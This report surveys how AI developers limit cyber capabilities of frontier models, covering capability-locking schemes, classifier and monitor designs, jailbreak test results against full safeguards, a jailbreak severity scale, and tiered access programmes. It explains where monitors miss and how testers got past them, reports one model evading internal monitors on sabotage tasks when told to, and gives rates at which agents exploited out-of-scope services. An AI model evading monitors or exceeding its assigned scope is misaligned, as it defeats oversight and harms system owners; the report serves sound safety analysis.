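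SudoLM (2025) turned the idea into access control. It trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, a method called preference training, so that only users with the credential can access particular areas of knowledge. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness that all such schemes share. The password is ordinary text, and the model has only learned to behave differently when it appears. An attacker with the weights can train the model to behave that way all the time, and the 2024 experiments showed that a few demonstrations are enough.

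One design uses a secret key instead of a credential in the prompt. The key lists pairs of components in different layers, covering about 5% of the parameters, and a user who has it swaps each pair to give the network restricted skills that the released version lacks. Both arrangements have to work, so the developer trains them together from the beginning, which adds about 5% to the cost of pretraining. The developer then fine-tunes only the swappable parameters on the private material and penalises any change in the public version.

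When El Feghali and colleagues tested models with up to 650 million parameters, the version with the key learned Spanish and the public version did not. A smaller model recalled all 400 invented biographies with the key and none without it. When they taught the larger model to follow instructions, its win rate on a standard comparison rose from about 50% to over 85% with the key, while the public version's fell to about 15%. They report that the lock resists fine-tuning and partial leaks of the key. But Spanish, the biographies and instruction-following are stand-ins for dangerous skills, chosen because models this small have none, and Spanish is much easier to separate from English than exploitation is from programming.

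### What Anthropic tried with Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic has tried something similar in a commercial model. A week after announcing Project Glasswing, it released Claude Opus 4.7 and wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. The company wanted to reduce cyber skill while improving everything else, but it did not name the method it used.

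CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw in a real open-source project from a description of it, over 1,507 tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that Opus 4.7 solved 73.1% on the first attempt and Claude Mythos Preview 83.1%. The blogger thezvi noted in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Opus 4.6 had scored 74%. Other abilities improved from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. The Decoder reported that accuracy on OfficeQA Pro, a test of reasoning about documents, rose from 57.1% to 80.6%, and Anthropic described notable gains in software engineering.

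Opus 4.7's cyber score stayed flat while its general scores rose, as would be expected if the reduction worked, but this is weak evidence because Anthropic has not published a comparison with a version trained without the reduction. Another test suggests the opposite. According to thezvi, Opus 4.7 made partial progress in 45.2% of trials when asked to turn Firefox crashes into exploits, compared with 22.8% for Opus 4.6. Full exploits remained rare, at 1.2% for Opus 4.7 and 0.8% for Opus 4.6.

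Whatever the experiment achieved, the model could reproduce nearly three-quarters of the flaws afterward. The safeguards around the model had a much larger effect, cutting its CyberGym score to 7.1%. By May 2026, Opus 4.8 scored 78.8% without safeguards, higher than both earlier models, and 1.0% with them.

### Whether cyber skill comes apart from coding skill

The main argument against removal is that there may be no distinct cyber skill to remove. To find the FreeBSD flaw, a model had to notice that the program checked the size of incoming data against the wrong limit. A programmer investigating a crash needs to notice the same thing. A model that couldn't notice such errors would be a poor debugger and would write them into its own code unawares.

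Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, comes close to testing this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states that the company did not deliberately train it on cybersecurity tasks. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic also withheld such training from Opus 4.8. The skill still grew, as these results measured without safeguards show.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
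| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model found at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: trials with a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: exploits that run the attacker's code | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

The OSS-Fuzz test gives a model fully patched open-source software and no hints. Opus 5 found flaws almost as often as Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable cyber model at the time. This is strong evidence that improving a model's general coding and reasoning also improves its ability to find flaws, whether or not the developer wants that.

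Exploitation looks somewhat more separable from general ability. Opus 5 equalled or beat Mythos 5 on many general tests but built far fewer complete exploits, so general ability probably does not explain the whole gap. Exploit writing draws on specialised techniques, such as ways around particular memory protections, and withholding practice may slow a model's progress in learning them. But withholding practice did not slow Opus 5 much, since its rate of full Firefox exploits was six times that of Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released only two months earlier.

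The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 hardly mattered for breaking into a weakly defended network. AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated networks with outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5. The early version completed one simulated attack on a company in 8 of 10 attempts.

Specific facts account for more of the danger in biology than in cybersecurity. A model that reasons well can still lack an unpublished or obscure laboratory detail, and it cannot work that detail out by running code. A cyber agent can often make up for missing knowledge by repeatedly testing a program and checking whether it crashes, which takes very few resources. The good results from filtering biothreat and medical text therefore probably overstate what filtering would do for cybersecurity.

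This is consistent with GRAM's cybersecurity module separating about as cleanly as the others, because Roland and colleagues filled that module with security research papers and left general code in the core. They measured how well the model predicted such papers, not whether it could find a flaw in code. They accept that clean separation may be impossible by any method when a restricted capability overlaps heavily with a wanted one. WMDP has a similar limit because it tests recall, so a model could forget every answer in it and still spot a missing bounds check.

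### Theft of the weights and changes of policy

A check outside the weights works only while the developer runs the model. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, and that Fable 5 passes blocked cyber requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Someone who stole the weights of Fable 5 would therefore have Mythos 5. Controls inside the weights vary widely in how much they would help in that case.

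| Control | What a thief gets | What the developer must do to change the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | A model that largely lacks the subject | Pretrain again |
| Unlearning | In most cases the skill, after some retraining | Train the finished model further |
| Removable module | The skill, if the stolen copy includes the module | Switch the module on or off, or pretrain again for a new subject |
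| Password in the prompt | The skill, after a few demonstrations | Train the finished model further |
| Secret rearrangement of weights | The public version, unless the key leaks too | Pretrain again for a new key |
| Classifier outside the model | The skill, at once | Retrain or reconfigure the classifier |

Modules protect less against theft than they appear to. A company that serves both defenders and the public from one GRAM model has to keep the cybersecurity module on its servers, where a thief would get it along with the rest of the model. Deleting the module protects copies the company releases on purpose, such as an open-weight release. The secret key protects better against theft because the company can store it apart from the weights, but whoever runs the model for approved users needs the key.

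Checks outside the model are much easier to adjust than skills inside it. When Anthropic released Opus 5, it began allowing all users to search source code for vulnerabilities while still blocking the same search in compiled programs, a technique attackers use more often. No method for removing a skill could separate the two, because they require nearly the same reasoning. Anthropic can also exempt a single approved customer from the checks. But it has to screen all traffic for as long as it offers the model and keep retraining the classifiers on new attacks.

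A company can instead maintain two sets of weights, as OpenAI does with GPT-5.6-Cyber, and pay to train, test and serve both. It can then cancel someone's access by closing their account. A leaked key to a downloaded model keeps working, because the developer cannot change the lock on copies it does not control.

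## Classifiers that block requests at run time

Classifiers around the model do most of the blocking of dual-use work. OpenAI and Anthropic both build them in stages, with a check that uses little compute screening all traffic and one that uses more examining only what looks suspicious.

### One request through OpenAI's safeguards

Suppose a user with an ordinary GPT-5.6 account asks Sol to combine several flaws in a company's remote-access software into one attack that takes over the server. OpenAI allows only users in its trusted-access programme to develop chained exploits like this or to use agents for large-scale vulnerability research. Sol's training should make it refuse, but suppose the user has disguised the request well enough that Sol begins to answer.

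While Sol writes, classifiers check its activations, the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes text. OpenAI trains these activation classifiers to recognise patterns that suggest harmful output is coming. When one appears, the system pauses the text it is sending to the user while a separate check examines the content. If the check confirms that the content is harmful, the answer ends there. Otherwise the text resumes. The patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train new classifiers for each one. It built them for Sol and Terra but not for Luna, the smallest model in the family.

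The conversation also passes through a two-stage monitor. The first stage is a fast classifier that checks only whether the content concerns cybersecurity or the other restricted field, biology and chemistry. OpenAI runs more than one version of this classifier, and a flag from any of them sends the conversation to the second stage, the safety reasoner, which is a language model trained to apply the company's policy. The reasoner assigns the answer to a category in OpenAI's list of threats, if one fits, and blocks the answer if that category is high-risk. In this example, it should classify the answer as chained exploitation and block it. The user can then retry the prompt on a less capable model.

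The topic classifier can flag conversations liberally, because a wrong flag only leads to a second check by the reasoner. Its misses matter more, because the reasoner never checks unflagged conversations.

### How much the monitor catches

OpenAI measured the monitor's recall, the share of harmful examples it flags. For cybersecurity, recall was 80.6% overall, 74.9% on prompts and 79.8% on the model's answers. OpenAI made the test set deliberately hard by including borderline cases from real use, conversations its investigators especially wanted to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour not yet seen in practice. The monitor would probably catch a larger share of ordinary malicious requests, most of which are less ambiguous.

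The three figures also indicate that checking prompts adds little to checking answers, assuming the overall figure counts an example as caught when either check flags it. If the two checks failed independently, they would together miss 25.1% × 20.2%, or about 5%, of examples, and recall would be about 95%. Actual recall is less than one percentage point higher than for answers alone, so most prompts that get past the monitor lead to answers that also get past it. An attacker who finds wording that works once can probably use it again, so multiplying the miss rate over many requests would greatly overstate the protection.

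Recall for biology was higher, at 94.8%. The two test sets differ, but one would expect this gap if harmful cyber requests resemble legitimate ones more closely than harmful biology requests do.

OpenAI also reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. It did not publish a false-block rate alongside the recall figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the increase comes from better accuracy rather than from blocking more activity of every kind. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards inconvenience harmless users.

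OpenAI kept the same design for GPT-6 Astra and added a separate monitor for misalignment. The older monitor looks for users seeking harmful help, while the new one looks for agents exceeding their instructions, for example by transferring sensitive data without authorisation. The new monitor examines the agent's written reasoning as well as its actions, and it can pause or end the session. It runs alongside the agent without holding up each action, so harm can occur before it intervenes.

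The new monitor also depends partly on the agent's own written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra controls the content of its reasoning better than Sol does. When instructed to avoid detection, Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI based these findings largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can do more than what it tends to do.

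### Four categories of use

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has a similar two-stage design. Anthropic screens all traffic with a probe, a small program that reads the model's activations. The probe passes suspicious conversations to a language model trained as a classifier, and the system combines both results to decide whether to block. Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of prohibited cyber conversations, including imitations of the jailbreaks it was most worried about and attacks that its automated attackers generated. It gave more weight to long agent tasks because they make large-scale abuse possible.

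Anthropic's published list of what its classifiers should and should not block is much more detailed than OpenAI's. It sorts cyber activity into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, evading antivirus software, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, privilege escalation, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block |
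| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Anthropic puts activities in the prohibited category when they help attackers far more than defenders. Some of these activities are still part of defensive work. Defenders regularly practise evading antivirus software and copying data out of a network, for example, but Anthropic prohibits both because they are so common in real attacks.

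The high-risk category covers most of what a penetration tester does. Because only context separates legitimate from harmful work, Anthropic plans to block these activities on Fable 5 until it has better ways to give access only to people it knows are acting in good faith. The rule therefore blocks legitimate testers by design, and a more accurate classifier would block them more consistently.

Such categories can be hard to apply to requests to find vulnerabilities. Fable 5's policy was to allow searches for flaws that other models could find and block searches for deeper ones. A user who submits a program and asks for its flaws does not know which kind it contains, and a classifier that receives only the request cannot determine this either. How hard a flaw is to find often becomes clear only after the model has found it.

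Fable 5.1, released in September, uses the rule that Anthropic introduced with Opus 5. This rule is easier to check because it depends only on whether the user submits source code or a compiled program. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code of the software they protect, and attackers often do not. That is true of commercial software whose maker keeps the code private, but the rule gives little protection to open-source projects such as Linux, FreeBSD and Firefox, because attackers can download their code. For these projects, the main barrier is now the block on turning a flaw into an exploit.

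### The safety margin

A classifier of this kind typically scores each request, and the developer chooses the score above which the system blocks. Harmful requests tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. In an invented example, a cut-off of 50 misses 5% of harmful requests and blocks 1% of legitimate ones. Lowering the cut-off to 30 might reduce the misses to 1% but raise the false blocks to 6%, without making the classifier any better at telling the two groups apart.

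Anthropic also blocks requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company made the margin much larger for this model than for any earlier one. It expected the false blocks to frustrate users but accepted them so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely.

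The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a weak jailbreak may move a request only slightly past the boundary, to material the developer would have preferred to allow. Anthropic distinguishes these minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviours.

Anthropic further expanded what its classifiers block after researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. Their report led to a US export-control order in June that took the model offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

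External tests of OpenAI's biology safeguards showed a similar trade-off. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Sol and Astra with safeguards in place. Sol refused 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, and Astra refused 82.9%. The share of harmless requests refused also rose, from 1% for Sol to 4.7% for Astra. These figures include refusals by the models themselves as well as blocks by classifiers, so they reflect the combined effect of many changes, not just a different classifier cut-off.

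A developer can also reduce the margin once it trusts its classifiers more. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes an update after which the biology classifier triggers on far fewer harmless requests than it did at launch. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that biology blocks fell by about 85% and that Anthropic still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

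Something similar happened in cybersecurity with Fable 5.1. Kelly, writing for Waxell, quotes Anthropic's estimate that the cyber safeguards would interrupt Claude Code users about 60% less per session than with Fable 5. Part of that drop presumably comes from the decision to allow vulnerability finding in source code, which removes blocks without making the classifiers more accurate. But Fable 5.1 also blocked significantly less purely defensive work, such as secure coding and incident response, which had always been in the benign category.

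Anthropic's other tests give some reason to think that the drop in false blocks reflects better classifiers and not just a looser cut-off. Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the ceiling of the company's test of harmful cyber requests, and the model resisted an automated attacker about as well as Fable 5 had. Anthropic still kept a wider margin for Fable 5.1 than for Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 is more capable, and the company expects this to cause more false blocks.

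### Falling back to a weaker model

On most interfaces, when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, which has its own cyber safeguards. Fable 5.1 uses the same fallback. OpenAI instead lets users choose whether to retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model in ChatGPT or in Codex, its coding tool.

Falling back to a weaker model makes a false block less disruptive. A programmer whose harmless debugging request triggers the classifier gets a somewhat worse answer and can carry on working. The fallback also lets the developer block more borderline requests than users would otherwise tolerate. False blocks remain a serious problem for defenders whose work requires the stronger model, because the weaker one lacks the extra ability they need.

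The fallback limits how much the stronger model helps an attacker. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Because the classifiers fired consistently across all of Anthropic's cyber tests, the company concluded that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on such tasks and gives attackers no extra help.

That conclusion is reasonable for undisguised attempts, but the safeguards took an average of 27 turns to flag an attempt, in a test that allowed 300. By then the stronger model could already have read the code and worked out how the flaw behaves. If Opus 4.8 continues from the same conversation, it starts with that analysis. Anthropic did not publish separate scores for Fable 5, so the value of those early turns is unknown.

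The fallback model also has to be safe enough to receive the requests. With its safeguards on, Opus 4.8 reproduced only 1.0% of the flaws in CyberGym, but the test did not include attempts to bypass the safeguards. When Anthropic ran an automated attacker against the model on a different, simpler set of offensive tasks, the attacker got it to complete 57% of them. An attacker who reaches Opus 4.8 through the fallback therefore faces weaker defences, although the model is also much worse at writing exploits.

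### Attacks on the complete safeguards

Jailbreak tests that switch the classifiers off measure only the model's refusals. Developers and outside testers have also attacked the complete systems, with very different amounts of time and inside information.

| System | Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automated search | Over 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time | The best universal jailbreak solved 10.0% of CyberGym tasks, then 0% after fixes |
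| GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI | Several rounds, with privileged access | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round |
| GPT-6 Astra | Four private firms | Privileged access | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |
| Fable 5 | AISI | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single offensive questions, then some steps of longer tasks |
| Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's | Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks for specific tasks, none universal |
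| Fable 5.1 | Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak, and no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |

OpenAI's automated result shows how much protection the classifiers add. Under the jailbreak, Sol solved 83.0% of the CyberGym tasks with blocking off, 10.0% with blocking on, and none after OpenAI's fixes. The 0% applies only to that jailbreak. A developer can train against an attack it knows about, so the result is weak evidence of protection against new ones.

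AISI reported jailbreaks to OpenAI and kept finding new ones after OpenAI improved the system. Testers often needed only hours to develop one. Some of the jailbreaks worked for long tasks in which an agent searches for vulnerabilities and develops exploits, and they did not seem to reduce the model's performance on public benchmarks. Before launching the model, OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix these jailbreaks, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

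Those testers could see the exact wording of the policy, the safety reasoner's written reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts as they happened, which a criminal could not. An outsider sees only that the system has blocked something and has to guess why, so finding a jailbreak should take longer. How much longer is unclear, and a well-funded group can spend months on it. AISI's results show that Sol's classifiers cannot reliably stop a skilled and well-informed attacker, but they do not show how often real attackers succeed.

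The results for Astra are better but harder to interpret. The four firms looked for jailbreaks that unlock forbidden behaviour while preserving the model's skill, and found none. Jailbreaks from earlier testing also failed to produce exploits on ExploitBench that met OpenAI's criteria. However, OpenAI's own search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and the company then addressed them. Four private firms had also tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, yet AISI was still finding universal jailbreaks in that model. If one set of testers finds no jailbreaks, that is therefore limited evidence that another set would find none.

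Anthropic estimates that the 100,000 attempts in its bug bounty took around 1,000 hours in total, or about 36 seconds each, so most cannot have been elaborate. Participants could not automate their attacks through an API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. A smaller private contest on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions without a successful jailbreak.

An automated attacker without those limitations did slightly better. Anthropic let it make up to 400 calls to the model and backtrack after each block. It completed 5% of a set of short offensive tasks when using Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and 73% with Opus 4.7. Anthropic had chosen tasks that its older models could usually complete, so the low rate is due to the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. Some of the tasks were simple and dual-use, and the company does not consider the remaining 5% a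 significant weakness.

AISI was still working on Fable 5 when Anthropic released the model. It warned against using the time it had spent to measure the model's robustness or compare it with other systems, because it had to adapt its methods to longer tasks. The table therefore cannot show whether Anthropic's classifiers are stronger than OpenAI's.

Even a better classifier could judge only the traffic that passes through it, as the tests of Fable 5.1 illustrate. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and found that in every case the model had answered requests that its policy allows. Four sessions still ended with a working exploit, because the testers also used a second, less capable model for the decisive steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results without Fable's help, which would mean that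 Fable contributed little, but the testers did not measure this.

Two other firms got even less from Fable 5.1. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that could serve as a weapon. An automated attacker from Gray Swan, which also ran the bug bounty, got useful information for 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use questions.

Anthropic expected Fable 5's classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but it does not claim that its classifiers are unbreakable. It planned to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. By that standard, the protection depends as much on detecting and fixing breaks as on preventing them.

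### Grading a jailbreak

A reported jailbreak could be anything from a harmless curiosity to a tool for mass attacks. Anthropic and its partners in Project Glasswing drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale to rate how serious a jailbreak is. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

The level depends on four scores:

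- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or offensive tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

Anthropic adds the scores to get a provisional level. Reviewers can raise this level, for instance if the jailbreak exposes a critical flaw in widely used software or if no fix is likely soon, but they cannot lower it. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores would have been.

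Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a logging component used by huge numbers of Java programs, to show why capability gain matters. In its example, a jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021 would be serious, because Anthropic assumes no other tool could find it then. If the same jailbreak led a model to find Log4Shell today, it would rate CJS-0, because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it. The model does the same thing in both cases, but attackers now have other ways to find the flaw.

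The Amazon finding would probably rate very low on this scale. Anthropic reports that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. The government had no agreed scale for deciding how seriously to take the report.

Measuring a jailbreak's severity relative to what other models can do has drawbacks. As freely available models improve, a developer's jailbreaks are rated less severe, even if its safeguards have not improved and the world has become more dangerous. The developer also benefits from finding that other models can do the same thing. Outsiders can check that claim by running the other models, if the developer gives them enough detail about the jailbreak. The scale is an early draft, and Anthropic has asked for criticism of it.

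### Why it helps to know who is asking

When few requests are malicious, a classifier blocks more legitimate requests than malicious ones, and by how much depends on who is asking. For example, if 0.1% of a million requests are malicious, a classifier with OpenAI's measured recall of 80.6% and an assumed false positive rate of 1% would catch 806 malicious requests, miss 194 and block 9,990 legitimate ones. Only about 7.5% of its blocks would be correct.

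The same classifier gives very different results for groups with other shares of malicious requests.

| Who sends the million requests | Malicious requests | Caught | Missed | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 1,000 | 806 | 194 | 9,990 | 7.5% |
| Vetted defenders | 10 | 8 | 2 | About 10,000 | 0.08% |
| Accounts with suspicious histories | 100,000 | 80,600 | 19,400 | 9,000 | 90% |

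The classifier flags 80.6% of malicious requests and 1% of legitimate ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that a request is malicious by 80.6, whoever sent it. For the general public, the odds rise from 1 to 999 to about 1 to 12. For vetted defenders, they rise from 1 to 99,999 to about 1 to 1,240, so a flagged request from them is still almost certainly legitimate.

This is an argument for using different cut-offs for different users. Suppose a looser setting catches only 40% of malicious requests but blocks just 0.1% of legitimate ones. Switching to it would prevent about 9,000 false blocks for vetted defenders and almost as many for the general public, but it would let through four more malicious requests from the defenders and 406 more from the public.

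Real vetted defenders would gain more than this from a looser setting, because their legitimate work looks much more like an attack than an average user's does. A penetration tester who writes exploits all day would trigger a standard classifier on far more than 1% of requests. The risk is that the assumed rate of ten malicious requests in a million from this group is too low. An attacker who steals a vetted account also gets the looser setting and can send more than ten malicious requests in an afternoon.

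## Tiered access: what each level unlocks

Vetted defenders can have looser safeguards than the general public, but they don't all need the same access. A penetration tester needs a model that will write exploits, while an analyst who sorts bug reports may only need help confirming that a flaw is real. Developers therefore offer several levels of access, and those that allow the most dangerous work are usually the hardest to get.

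### Promoting, managing or denying access

These schemes follow a strategy called differential access, which means controlling who can use a model's cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. A developer who focuses only on preventing misuse may withhold a capability from everyone. Attackers can still use open-weight models, steal a stronger model or train their own, and defenders would then face tools they had never been able to use.

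A developer can promote a capability, manage access to it, or deny access by default. Promotion means open access, sometimes with subsidies or early access for particular defenders. It suits weaker capabilities, especially those that open-weight models already match, because restricting them would hinder defenders and barely affect attackers. Managed access means checking users and adjusting what each of them can do, which takes administrative work and slows adoption. Denial by default limits a capability to a few selected defenders or, in the extreme case, to the developer and governments. It suits capabilities that rival those of state hackers, but most defenders get no direct benefit.

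How much access to give depends on how capable the model is, what the developer wants to achieve and who the defenders are. A defender's maturity is its ability to use the model securely, and its criticality is how much other people depend on it. A defender can have high criticality and low maturity. For example, a small water utility may serve a whole town but have no security staff. It badly needs protection, but an agent that writes exploits would be a liability there. The developer could instead give access to a security firm that serves many utilities, or give the utility a less capable tool.

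### OpenAI's three levels

OpenAI's general models come with the default level of access. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that the broadly released version of Astra can do defensive work, but OpenAI makes some of the model's cyber capabilities harder to access than others.

The next level, Daybreak Blue, offers general-purpose models with safeguards adapted to authorised defence. OpenAI recommends that most defenders start with it for work such as finding vulnerabilities, analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking patches. When OpenAI introduced Blue in August 2026, it removed the system-level safeguards that had been blocking much of this work. Sol's trained refusals stayed in place, so it could still refuse to run a penetration test on a live production system.

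Daybreak Red gives approved users separate models trained for security work, which will develop exploits and test defences. OpenAI gave the newest, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected Red customers in November and planned to extend it to all of them over the following weeks, as Shao reported. At the same time, OpenAI opened early testing of Astra through Blue to more organisations and individual researchers.

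GPT-6 Cyber is a clear improvement on its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber. It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for the older model, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026). Its lead over Astra is harder to judge. InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports a test on web applications whose source code the models could not see. GPT-6 Cyber exploited 40.3% of the flaws and Astra 32%, which suggests a moderate difference in skill. On RemoteExploitBench, which uses flaws in the widely used programs GitLab, PostgreSQL and Jenkins, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra with Blue access refused all of them. That gap mainly reflects Astra's refusals, which give no indication of how well it could have done the tasks.

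OpenAI also tested whether the models stayed within the limits of an assignment, which matters because users in this tier run powerful agents against real systems. Without the safety instructions OpenAI adds in normal use, GPT-6 Cyber avoided exploiting services outside its scope in 99.93% of cases, up from 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, so violations fell from about one case in 18 to one in 1,400. With the instructions, GPT-6 Cyber committed no violations.

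For both Blue and Red, OpenAI blocks help in tampering with machinery or the industrial systems that control it, attacking systems that people's safety depends on, or causing grave injuries or large-scale destruction.

This arrangement grew out of Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI started in February 2026. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first organisations to join, including large banks, network companies and security firms, and stated that access should grow with trust, validation and safeguards. By June there were three levels: standard GPT-5.5, the same model with more precise safeguards, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for offensive testing. Blue and Red replaced the upper two levels in August.

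In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced a $1 billion commitment to subsidised access, training and technical support for organisations that protect essential services. This addresses the water utility's problem more directly than a new tier would, because the utility may lack money and expertise as well as permission.

### From Project Glasswing to Anthropic's three tiers

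Anthropic's initial policy was close to denial by default. In April 2026, it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to roughly 50 partners in Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in June, based in over 15 countries. They added industries that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many were companies or nonprofits that maintain software other organisations rely on.

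Anthropic mainly chose partners whose code could cause catastrophic harm if successfully attacked. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner also had to meet security requirements before it received the model. Securing a widely used program also protects people outside Glasswing, so a small membership could have a large effect.

That effect depends on partners fixing what they find. Anthropic wrote in June that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them, and it planned to shift its support accordingly. It also expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools, which is more than a programme with 200 hand-picked members could grow to include.

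The company already ran a second, less exclusive program, the Cyber Verification Program, which gave vetted professionals access to its Opus and Sonnet models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced plans to broaden the permitted work and add Mythos-class models later, along with $35 million in credits for open-source security. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), published on October 6, introduced three tiers, all of which include the company's most capable models. Blanco (2026), in *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso*, describes the change as a merger of Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program.

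Defense Access is for security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers, bug bounty hunters and independent researchers. It covers malware analysis, incident response, and vulnerability triage and validation. Red Team Access is for penetration testing firms and in-house teams whose main work is offensive, and it adds exploit development and authorised attacks. Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank payment networks, as well as research into the most severe techniques. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for that tier.

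Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* limits each organisation to 75 approved users for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access. Administrators count towards the limit, and if an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds it, all of its workspaces lose access until it removes the extra users. A company can hold several tiers and assign each to a different team. Anthropic recommends treating every grant like any other privileged access, which applies the principle of least privilege to a model.

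Defense Access has no default limit for organisations. On the Team subscription plan, it applies to everyone in the organisation because the plan cannot restrict it to certain users. A small company's salespeople could therefore get the looser safeguards meant for its security staff. The salespeople are unlikely to misuse this access deliberately, but an intruder would have more accounts with looser safeguards to steal.

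In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. The last rule stops only users who reveal their intent. The list is much shorter than the one for the public version of Fable 5, which includes malware development and evading antivirus software. Red Team Access permits users to develop offensive tools and imitate real attackers' methods, so it presumably allows some of that work.

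Operating critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation for the highest tier. Anthropic expects Defense Access to suit most operators, and an applicant for Specialized Access must show which authorised work it cannot do with Red Team Access. Glasswing selected organisations largely by what would happen if someone attacked them, while the new tiers depend more on the kind of work the applicant does.

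Google runs a comparable scheme, the Fairwind Program, for a trusted group of cloud customers, government agencies and security partners (Google, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, some partners get exclusive access to Gemini models for cybersecurity, for use in CodeMender, an agent that finds and repairs flaws. Shao reported in November that Google had also begun offering vetted defenders Gemini 4 Argon, one of its most advanced general models, without cyber guardrails.

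The table compares the levels that OpenAI and Anthropic offer.

| Tier | Eligible users | Work unlocked | Safeguards that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI default | General users | Secure coding, code review and patching | Classifiers and trained refusals |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Finding vulnerabilities, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Trained refusals of openly offensive work; blocks on harm to industrial and safety-critical systems |
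| Daybreak Red | Approved individuals and organisations; selected customers first for GPT-6 Cyber | Advanced vulnerability research, exploit validation, security testing | The same blocks on harm to industrial and safety-critical systems |
| Claude default | General users | Secure coding, patching known flaws, sorting security alerts | Classifiers that block most other cyber work |
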